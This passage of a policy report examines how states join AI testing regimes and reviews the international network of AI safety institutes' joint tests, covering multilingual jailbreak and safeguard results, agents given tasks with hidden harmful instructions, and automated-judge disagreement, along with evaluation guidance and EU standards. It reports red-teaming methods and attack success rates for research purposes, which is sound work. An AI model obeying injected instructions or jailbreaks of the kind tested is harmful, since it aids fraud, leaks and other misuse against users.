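In Drezner's account of genetically modified crops, the rest of the world divides into two camps, but a hedging state may prefer to belong to both. Economists call the consumer equivalent "multihoming", where a user adopts two incompatible systems, such as two games consoles, to get the benefits of each. *Endogenous Multihoming and Network Effects*, a study of competition between such systems, finds that the usual prediction of fierce competition for users depends on each consumer buying only one system. According to IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (2020), several networks may be able to survive side by side if some users can join more than one.

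A simple model applies this to testing. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative. A state already belongs to regime A and is considering regime B. Four quantities matter:

- b is the value of joining B, including any insurance it provides if A fails.
- c is the cost of carrying out the tests that B requires.
- s is the share of the state's A tests that B accepts, from 0 to 1.
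- p is the penalty for belonging to both, such as lost goodwill or reduced cooperation.

The state has to pay only for the tests that B does not accept from A, which cost (1 − s)c. It therefore joins B as well if

b > (1 − s)c + p.

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 6, and testing under either costs 4. Joining only A yields 10 − 4 = 6. With no reuse and no penalty, joining both yields 10 + 6 − 4 − 4 = 8, so the state joins both. The table shows how a penalty and reuse change that choice.

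| Penalty (p) | Share of tests reused (s) | A alone | Both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | Both |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | A alone |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | Both |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A alone |

A penalty of 3 makes the state drop B. If B then accepts half of the state's existing tests, the state saves 2 and rejoins. With that penalty, the state rejoins only if B accepts more than a quarter of the tests. If the penalty p is greater than b, the full benefit of joining B, the state stays out even when B accepts every test, as in the last row.

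The state keeps A either way, so the value of A does not appear in the condition. It still matters indirectly, because a regime that offers more can threaten to take more away. This is one reason access to frontier models could shape membership of testing bodies, even if those bodies never discuss access.

The model also separates technical problems from political ones. Engineers can work on s by aligning test items and reporting formats. A crosswalk, a published table matching one framework's requirements to another's, may help them find the overlap. But s stays at zero until B's authorities accept the results, however similar the tests are. The penalty is even harder for a hedger to influence, because a great power can impose it for reasons unrelated to testing.

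### Why hedgers can both join regimes together and keep them apart

States that belong to both regimes have the strongest reason to make tests reusable. In the example, a state in both spends 4 on testing twice, and would save 4 if B accepted all its A tests. A state in A alone would save nothing. Hedgers should therefore be the ones who fund translation between frameworks, propose common report formats and ask each side to accept the other's results. With full reuse and no penalty, a state in both would get 12, twice the value of joining A alone.

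When states join both sides, the great powers also lose less by keeping separate rules. If ten other states divide evenly between the two powers in the earlier game, each power gets 1 from separate rules instead of the 5 it would get if everyone used its standard. If the whole difference comes from the five missing states, each one lowers a power's payoff by 0.8. If three states in each camp then join the other as well, each power is missing only two states, and separate rules are worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. That is more than the 3 it would get by accepting its rival's standard, so neither power has a reason to give way.

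The split has become stable, even though the two powers together get 6.8 from it and would get 8 from a common standard. The hedgers also pay for duplicate tests, which neither great power has to do. *Multihoming and compatibility* (Doğanoğlu and Wright, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. When customers buy from both of two incompatible suppliers, compatibility can become more desirable for society but less attractive to the suppliers. Governments don't compete on price as companies do, so the paper supports the logic of the argument more than the size of the effect.

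Making tests more reusable can strengthen the split. As the worked example showed, a higher s brings more states into both regimes, which leaves each power with fewer states to gain by merging its rules with the other's. The powers might welcome this. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a study of digital converters, finds that rival firms will agree to supply converters cheaply unless network effects are very large, because converters weaken price competition between them. Washington and Beijing could likewise tolerate some translation between their rules if it spared them from competing hard for every third country.

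That outcome would disappoint anyone hoping for one global standard, but it might suit a hedging state very well, because such a state most needs each regime to accept its test results. Two sets of rules whose results are widely accepted could serve it better than a single set that each government insists on applying for itself.

The number of states in both regimes could rise under either effect, so counting them won't show which is stronger. If the pressure to reuse tests is stronger, regulators in one regime should begin to accept reports from the other, dual members should repeat fewer tests, and the great powers should eventually revise their requirements to match. If dual membership mainly makes it easier for the regimes to stay different, it should grow while their requirements stay apart or drift further. Hedgers would keep testing twice, and neither power would adopt the translations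 they produce. A fall in dual membership after threats or demands for exclusivity would suggest that penalties outweigh both effects.

### Security, capacity and secrecy

The model treats the penalty as part of a bargain over standards, but a great power with security motives may not be bargaining over them. It might exclude a dual member because it fears that test methods or weaknesses in AI models will reach its rival, and an offer to align the rules would not ease that fear. A power may also prefer the split if a common standard would help its rival more, in which case the game no longer offers gains that both sides want.

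Testing also costs some states more than others. If B's value stays at 6 and the penalty at 3, a well-equipped institute that can run B's tests for 2 will join both regimes even if B accepts none of its existing tests, because the penalty and the testing total only 5. An institute that has to hire staff and rent computing power for 8 will join only if B accepts more than 62.5% of its existing tests. The same penalty therefore excludes the poorer state first, and the states that most need their results accepted may be the least able to work towards that acceptance.

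Secrecy limits reuse even between regimes that trust each other's competence. B can accept a test only if it can see enough of the items, scoring and logs to judge it, which is hardest when the items are too dangerous to disclose. So the share of reusable tests is likely to be highest for ordinary product failures and lowest for the most serious risks. Two regimes could accept each other's results on chatbots' refund policies while sharing almost nothing about weapons, and a single value of s would not show that difference.

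## Three joint tests by national institutes: design, results and division of labour

One regime can reuse another's test results only if two institutes that apply the same method get roughly the same answer. The Network has tried this in three joint testing exercises, in which several members design, run or analyse a test together. The exercises accompanied meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the last two, the organisers were more interested in learning how to test than in the scores.

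The smallest of the three joint tests was the November 2024 pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test items). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute ran a benchmark in 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The network's other seven members gave "input", but the pilot's report doesn't name them.

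The pilot showed that small differences in method could affect the results, and the later exercises give some idea of which ones matter.

### Ten languages and two models

The second exercise had a multilingual strand and a cybersecurity strand. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The multilingual strand is better documented. Vij, Chua and colleagues explain in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that this strand tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a language model can do the grading.

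The institutes started with 699 English prompts in five categories of harm. Of these, 251 were designed to make the model override its instructions (jailbreaking) and 148 concerned private information. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Native speakers and translation software produced more than 6,000 new prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages had only part of the set.

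Singapore used its own software to run the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 (27B) from Google. A third model graded the replies. The institutes then had speakers of each language grade them, and the human grade counted when it differed from the model's. A reply was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. All languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Even languages with plenty of training data, such as Mandarin and Japanese, scored below English. But on privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest overall. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in one category.

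Some of these scores don't measure what their labels suggest. One model answered 62% of the Japanese prompts from one dataset in English, and one answered more than 75% of its Telugu prompts in English. Some Telugu replies were so garbled that they passed as harmless. A model can therefore do well on a safety test because it does not understand the language, and its score may fall as its grasp of the language improves.

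### How much the grader matters

The automated judge disagreed with the human graders in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The disagreements most often arose when the model opened with a warning but then supplied harmful content, and the judge gave it credit for the warning.

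In Japan's chapter, the choice of grader changed one model's score by about as much as the choice of language did. Human graders rejected 81 of the model's 400 replies, giving it a score of about 80%. The automated judge rejected only 41 of those 81 and no others, giving it a score of about 90%.

Human graders disagreed with one another as well. The Korean institute's four reviewers often differed, and some changed their own marks on a second look. In one case the French and English replies had similar content, but the French annotator found the detail actionable and the English one did not. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, which suggests that human inconsistency does not account for the main finding.

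Canada's annotators ran into a problem that better grading can't solve. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, 50 years after the year of Eliot's death, so it could no longer be infringed there. Where the law differs, two countries may need different reference answers for the same item, and could have good reason to report different scores even if they follow an identical procedure.

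### The repeat runs in Japan and Australia

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, using the same settings as Singapore but a slightly different inference environment (the hardware and software on which a model runs). This is the closest thing to a plain replication in the three exercises.

Vij and colleagues do not compare either run with Singapore's, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the computing environment affected the results. Japan's chapter supports the general finding about languages. In what appears to be Japan's own run, prompts that tried to override a model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% and 23% for the other. Australia's chapter says that the two models gave acceptable replies to 65% and 67% of such prompts in Mandarin, but does not make clear whose run produced these figures.

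The remaining evidence of stability comes from Singapore's checks before the main test. Singapore ran the English set three times and the Japanese set twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run for everything else. It did not publish the spread of those results, which a regulator would want when deciding whether to rely on a foreign score.

### Agents that leak information or commit fraud

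The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents in two strands. Singapore led the strand on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the cybersecurity strand used an American implementation of one benchmark.

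For the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending e-mail or moving money. The tasks were of three kinds, and a pass meant something different in each:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused.
- In 38 tasks the request was harmless, but material that the agent read along the way contained a harmful instruction. The agent passed if it did not carry out that instruction.
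- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague, or carried a risk that the user had overlooked. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification.

The agents were Model A, a larger closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Models C and D served as judges, but human annotators decided the official scores.

The table combines figures from the language chapters. The Japanese and Mandarin pass rates are calculated from the results for each kind of task, and the Telugu rates are the lowest values in the published ranges. Most disagreement rates are averages of the results for fraud and leakage.

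| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed | Judge C disagreed with humans | Judge D disagreed with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 16% | 25% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% | No figure | No figure |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% | 43% | 55% |
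| Telugu | 33% | 14% | 35–40% | 35–40% |

Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average and Model B about 23%. These rates are well below those of the second exercise, but the models, tasks and pass criteria had all changed, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

With 156 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around Model A's English score is about eight percentage points either way. English's lead over Kiswahili could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over Telugu almost certainly isn't. Model B was safer in French than in English. It also resisted harmful hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian annotators think this was because it was worse at following them in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

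The judges' disagreement rates are not fully comparable. Seah and colleagues give overall ranges of 15–36% for Judge C and 23–41% for Judge D, but the Hindi and Mandarin chapters report figures outside these ranges. The overall ranges count a disagreement only when one grader passes a task and the other fails it. Some chapters also looked at disagreements over the type of failure, which probably explains the difference.

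Even the English baseline varies from chapter to chapter. Model A's English pass rate is 57% in Canada's chapter and about 60% in France's and South Korea's, apparently for the same replies. The gap is small, and differences in how unclassifiable cases were treated could explain it. Still, it arose among institutes that shared data and annotation guides, which rival regimes would not share.

### How two graders can agree on a score by accident

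Japan's chapter compares human marks with those of one automated judge for each kind of task. Combined with the number of tasks of each kind, its English figures for Model A give this result:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed by humans | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
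| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The human and automated judges both arrived at 56%, yet they must have disagreed about at least 30 tasks. The automated judge was too lenient with harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and the two errors cancelled out. A government that compared only the totals would conclude that the automated judge was as good as a human. France's institute reached a similar conclusion from its own data and recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

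Matching totals are weak evidence that two regimes measure the same thing. Before agreeing to accept foreign results, regulators would need to compare marks item by item, which requires access to the items and the replies.

### What changed when institutes varied the settings

Several institutes changed one part of the third exercise at a time. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. It tested Model A at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in the pass rate. It also compared open-weight models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks that it could not fully explain. Automated judges graded all these runs, so their errors may account for some of the pattern.

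France rewrote the instructions for the automated judge. Under the original instructions, the judge had to work out the kind of task before grading it, although the testers already knew. Under the French version, it assessed only the outcome and whether the tools had worked. France tried this version in a full run with another model as a proof of concept, but Seah and colleagues do not say how much it changed the scores.

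The cybersecurity strand varied more. The UK, the EU and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two public benchmarks of 40 and 79 tasks. They first agreed on a common temperature, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Each institute then changed individual settings from this baseline.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Model E solved about 68% of tasks on the easier benchmark and 11% on the harder one, while Model F solved 57% and 8%. In the joint statistical analysis, changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Repeated attempts reduced the uncertainty until about the fifth attempt, after which further attempts made little difference.

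Higher temperatures lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's, but the published accounts differ on which was which. The report's key findings and the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* identify Model F as the affected model. The detailed analyses identify Model E, whose average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The detailed analyses are probably right, since they include the data.

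This strand also offers better evidence about computing environments than the repeat runs of the second exercise. One task required an online file that the test computer couldn't reach, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task in all ten attempts. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

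More capable models might have worked around many of these faults. But an institute with a differently configured computer could have reported higher scores for the same models, and readers could not have told why from the scores alone. When institutes use each other's results across borders, a description of the test machine and full logs may matter as much as agreement on the temperature setting.

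### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Members did different work in the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues (2026) examine who had design authority over the tests and who had infrastructure authority over the resources used to run them. They divide design authority into two kinds. An institute that sets the harms, metrics and scoring rules has authority over the framework, while one that supplies tasks or translations under someone else's rules has authority only over content.

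These two kinds of power are part of a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator can use resources, adequacy whether the test is rigorous and suits its setting, and independence whether the evaluator could choose targets, publish and continue without anyone's permission.

Adan and colleagues first applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects. Projects that Africans designed but that depended on others' infrastructure had at most partial independence. Only two projects, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and one by South African universities, reached a high level of independence, and both controlled design and infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

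They then coded each institute's role in the joint exercises. Ten institutes and three exercises gave 29 records rather than 30, because the American institute was absent from the third exercise. For each record, the coders noted whether the institute led, added new parts such as tasks or metrics, did only language work and analysis, or had no recorded design role. They also noted whether it ran the main tests, ran its own tests or variations, or had no recorded model runs. Three researchers coded every case and settled disagreements by discussion. Singapore and the UK had a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight institutes in two. The table shows in how many exercises each institute led, designed new parts or ran models.

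| Institute | Led or designed new parts | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all eight cases where an institute led, it also ran models. Middle powers held seven of the eight lead roles, including three held by Singapore. This is fairly strong evidence that a middle power can hold both kinds of authority in a shared test. It is weaker evidence about tests of the most advanced closed models, where the developer or its government can withhold access.

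Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its institute graded Kiswahili replies and wrote the chapter on them. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with their tools, and helped analyse the cybersecurity records. France's was the only other institute without a lead role to contribute new tasks. The Kenyan tasks proved useful beyond Kenya, since both agents refused one of them in English but carried it out in Telugu.

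Kenya still had authority only over content. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed the lead institutes' framework. Of the four institutes without a lead role that contributed substantively to the design of the third exercise, only Kenya had no documented model runs.

Canada was in a similar position, although it is far richer. It translated, graded and analysed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu in the second exercise, and Farsi and Telugu again in the third. It also helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues record no model runs by Canada in any exercise. They conclude that national income alone can't explain the division of labour.

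### Were the roles imposed or chosen?

Adan and colleagues coded roles from published documents, and they note that a role missing from a report may still have existed. Seven of the ten pilot records are blank because the documents don't report a role. The sources also conflict on Japan's role in the third exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader, while the coding lists it only as a contributor.

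The entry stating that Canada ran no models is also open to question. In the third exercise, the Canadian chapters on Farsi and Telugu describe an additional test in which a small safety model screened the prompts and flagged nearly all of them as harmful. This screening could reasonably count as a test of Canada's own, so the entry is accurate only if it refers to the models under examination.

The more important uncertainty is about motive. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from documents whether an institute wanted to run models but couldn't, or preferred to specialise. Their records give some support to specialisation. The United States ran no documented tests in the second exercise and Japan ran none in the third, though both had the means. Canada had speakers of languages that few other members could cover, so language work may have been its most useful contribution.

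There is also a good scientific reason for one institute to run everything. When Singapore runs all the languages on one platform, differences between languages can't come from differences between computers, as they could if nine institutes each ran their own part. So an arrangement that leaves some members without control over the infrastructure can produce more reliable comparisons.

The specialisation argument is less convincing for Kenya. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power, so it might have had no realistic choice about its role. The study shows that the institutes that led the tests also ran them, but it leaves open whether anyone kept Kenya or Canada from doing more.

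Seah and colleagues found that the automated judges were generally least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that these are languages of participants with little control over the infrastructure. They also suggest that the two are linked, but the evidence for this is weak. Singapore, a lead institute, handled Hindi, and in the second exercise the judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leads. A shortage of training data in some languages and the difficulty of the tasks are at least as plausible as causes.

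The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. In the cybersecurity strand, three institutes ran the same baseline before each changed something, which suggests a way to do this while keeping results comparable. Kenya could likewise run its own fraud tasks alongside a common set that everyone runs. Testing small models need not be expensive. The South African project in the study used university computers and paid cloud services, with no outside funding.

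### Agreement with nothing at stake

Shared methods are feasible. Nine governments agreed on prompts, pass criteria and grading guides across languages as different as Korean and Kiswahili, and they improved the method between exercises. After the second exercise, participants pointed out that annotators could see the automated judge's marks, which might have influenced them. In the third, Singapore kept those marks on a separate sheet and added a second judge.

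The exercises also included a limited kind of reuse, in which most members graded replies that Singapore had generated instead of running the models themselves. Governments may find this division of labour easier to accept than a foreign institute's verdict, especially where their laws differ.

The exercises provide much less evidence about whether a government would accept a result that mattered. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large were 2024 models already on the market. The later reports don't identify which model received which score, so a ministry can't use them to choose a product. The main results in the multilingual and the leakage and fraud strands come from single runs. No developer was waiting for permission to release a model, and no member had to act on a finding that hurt one of its own companies. Governments find it easier to cooperate under these conditions.

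The exercises also did not test cooperation between the American and Chinese sides. No Chinese institution took part, the models the Network named are American and French, and Australia and Canada handled the Mandarin and Cantonese evaluations. The third exercise shows that the group can work without the United States, at least when it can obtain the models some other way. The United States was participating again by December 2025, when CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting (NIST, 2026).

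Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise in their search up to October 2026. Since the third exercise, the Network's main joint product has been written guidance, including the best-practice document that UK AISI (2026) announced in July. In a more demanding experiment, two institutes would separately test the same unreleased model and publish both sets of results, and a third government would then have to decide whether to rely on them.

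## Comparing the documents: guidance, standards and law on AI evaluation

The Network's guidance is one of many documents on AI testing, which differ greatly in how binding they are. A developer can ignore the guidance without penalty. Following certain formal standards gives a developer a legal advantage in Europe, and it must obey EU law to sell there.

### What the Network agreed and what it left out

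The Network's eight points of consensus from February 2026 are general enough that a Chinese laboratory could probably accept all of them. According to UK AISI, the points are that evaluators should set an objective before they test, make their methods open and repeatable, fit the set-up to the kind of test, check the quality of the results, report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

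The July guide turns some of these principles into instructions. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that CAISI released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide has full sections on the first two but none on the third. It includes instructions to report uncertainty and keep logs, but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

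The guide mainly covers automated capability tests that someone else has already built. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps a human user. The Network's second joint exercise tested safeguards in ten languages and its third tested agents, so its written guidance doesn't yet cover most of what its members have practised together. The Network says it may return to the excluded areas.

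The guide cites the American text as an initial public draft, although the comment period closed on 31 March. If NIST changes the final version, the guide will point to practices that the other nine members haven't jointly agreed to. NIST also noted in February that the Network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. But the guide also uses non-American sources, referring evaluators to Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications and to British work on drawing out a model's full abilities.

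### Who answered the open questions

In February the members also listed five questions they had not settled. Canada, France, Singapore and the EU's AI Office wrote the answers that have been published.

| Open question | Main answer from | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how harm could occur? | EU AI Office | A post on the risks that a test addresses |
| What should evaluators with few resources do first? | France | Identify the decision that the test will inform, then start with light tests |
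| What should evaluators disclose? | Canada | Disclose as much as possible, but withhold dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No separate answer; Canada comments | Use templates, but keep them flexible |
| How should evaluators test whole systems? | Singapore | Recreate the conditions in which people will use the system |

This gives middle powers a real part in design, although most of them are extending a structure that NIST drafted. For instance, Canada's comment on templates links to a CAISI template.

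The Canadian document has the most direct consequences for states outside the Network. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), separates three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand a result, and developers get detailed findings so that they can fix weaknesses. Trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the ministry names the Network's members as suitable recipients of results about jailbreaks. India or Vietnam could also receive such material, but would first have to persuade the sender to trust them.

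Besides danger, another reason for secrecy is that developers can train on published test items, which spoils the test. The ministry therefore suggests that evaluators keep a large share of their items private, although this makes it harder for an outside government to accept the result.

Singapore's answer raises a different difficulty, because a test of a whole system should reflect that system's users, tools, filters and applicable law. The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare across deployments, and it lists shared reporting standards as unfinished work. A test that is more realistic for a Singaporean bank may therefore be less useful to a regulator in Nairobi.

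### Two evaluators can follow the guide and still disagree

According to the guide, evaluators who compare models should always mark the answers with the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out the most that each model can do.

In an invented example, two institutes compare models X and Y on the same items. The first gives both models an identical prompt, and X scores 80% while Y scores 60%. The second spends a week finding the best prompt for each model, and X scores 82% while Y scores 79%. Both institutes have followed the guide, but the first has measured how the models respond to one fixed prompt, while the second has come closer to measuring their abilities. A government that worries about misuse needs the second result, because a determined attacker will also look for the best prompt.

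If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. The guide therefore tells evaluators to split the test items into three sets. They use perhaps two to five items for first experiments, adjust the prompts on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, and take the reported score only from the remaining 20–30%.

This protects against false precision but uses up data. The shop's chatbot scored 85% on 200 items, with a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points either way. If the evaluator had reserved 50 of those items for the final score, the standard error would have been √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 5 points, and the interval about ten points either way. A second institute could then report 77% without contradicting the first. The guide acknowledges that the number of items matters more than the percentages, so a small institute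 may do better to borrow a large test than write its own.

The company hosting a model can also affect the result, because it may compress the model or limit how much text it can read at once. The guide warns that this can materially change the model's capabilities. It asks evaluators to record who hosted the model and to investigate large differences from published scores. That advice should help evaluators explain the kind of environment faults that affected the third joint exercise.

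### What shared software settles without a treaty

Software can standardise details that diplomats would never negotiate. Inspect, which the British institute released in 2024, splits a test into a set of items, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. It records each run in a common log format, so an institute in Nairobi can load a test written in London, run it on another model and send back logs that the British institute can read. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, also packages benchmarks with the tools to run them.

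Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They want it to become the industry standard, partly because British companies would gain an advantage from a workforce trained on it. In the coordination game, this advantage is the bonus that goes to the owner of the winning standard.

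Other countries give up little by adopting Inspect, though. It is open-source, so users can keep and change their copies even if the British government stops supporting it. An institute can also use Moonshot alongside Inspect.

But evaluators using the software still have to choose the questions, the model that acts as judge and the score that is good enough, so two regimes could run Inspect with opposite answer keys. Shared tools make it easier to find where a disagreement lies, and they remove disagreements caused by careless programming.

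### Who votes on the formal standards

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC. Its subjects include AI testing, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body, which in some countries is a private organisation. At the enquiry stage, a draft normally passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard alone.

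Both countries belong to the parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its meeting in São Paulo in May. They include eleven of the eighteen states this report counts as middle powers: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The other seven, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Spain, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, are not listed. Each subcommittee has its own membership, so some of those seven may still vote in SC 42.

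The senior posts are less evenly spread. The American National Standards Institute provides SC 42's secretariat and manages its parent committee. ISO lists Wael Diab, an American, as SC 42's chair until the end of 2027. These posts carry no extra votes, but their holders learn about new work early, and Büthe and Mattli found that learning early is a large part of winning in such bodies.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. They have members in 34 countries, including France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. Only these members can vote, with one delegation per country, according to CEN-CENELEC. Since 2023, however, an EU regulation has allowed only national bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area to make the final decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. British experts can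 help draft those standards, but the British body cannot take part in the final decisions.

The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it stated that seven of its officials were registered there as observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts. The Commission's main power is to decide whether to cite a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity".

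Outsiders can find it hard to see who shapes these standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominate the work. When it asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This also matters to foreign governments, because their exporters will use standards whose authors they may be unable to identify.

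### The first European standard is about management

EN 18286, which members approved in June 2026, is JTC 21's first finished standard under the AI Act. It could be used for the presumption of conformity from 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard sets requirements for how a company organises its work, not for how well its AI performs. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. It is meant mainly for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company could follow it fully and still need separate tests of whether its software treats applicants fairly. JTC 21 is preparing further standards on subjects such as risk management,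 cybersecurity and logging.

CEN-CENELEC describes JTC 21 as adopting relevant international standards, particularly from SC 42, while reflecting European values and requirements. EN 18286, however, is a "home-grown" text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, even though an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. EN 18286 also overtook another standard that Europe was developing with ISO and the IEC. Europe probably wrote its own text because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

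The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its national standards body published the text as a British standard on 23 July, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). British companies that want European customers have a good reason to follow the standard, which is the convergence through market size that Drezner would predict.

### What EU law requires of the most advanced models

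Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate possible systemic risks since August 2025. Article 55 of the AI Act requires these providers to use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

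The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter. Companies that sign it accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. They also accept that evaluation continues throughout a model's life.

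The phrase "state of the art" could give voluntary guidance some legal weight. If the AI Office came to regard the Network's guide as good current practice, a developer that ignored it might have to explain why. The effect would be limited for now, because the guide does not cover safeguards or agents. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, either. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, calls this question "not straightforward" in *New paper in Science* (2026), and the Network's guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

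Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself in certain circumstances and demand access to it, including to its source code. The Network's documents give no member such a right. But the power applies only to models offered in Europe, so it does little to help an evaluator who wants to test a model that the developer has kept out of the European market.

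### How a crosswalk works

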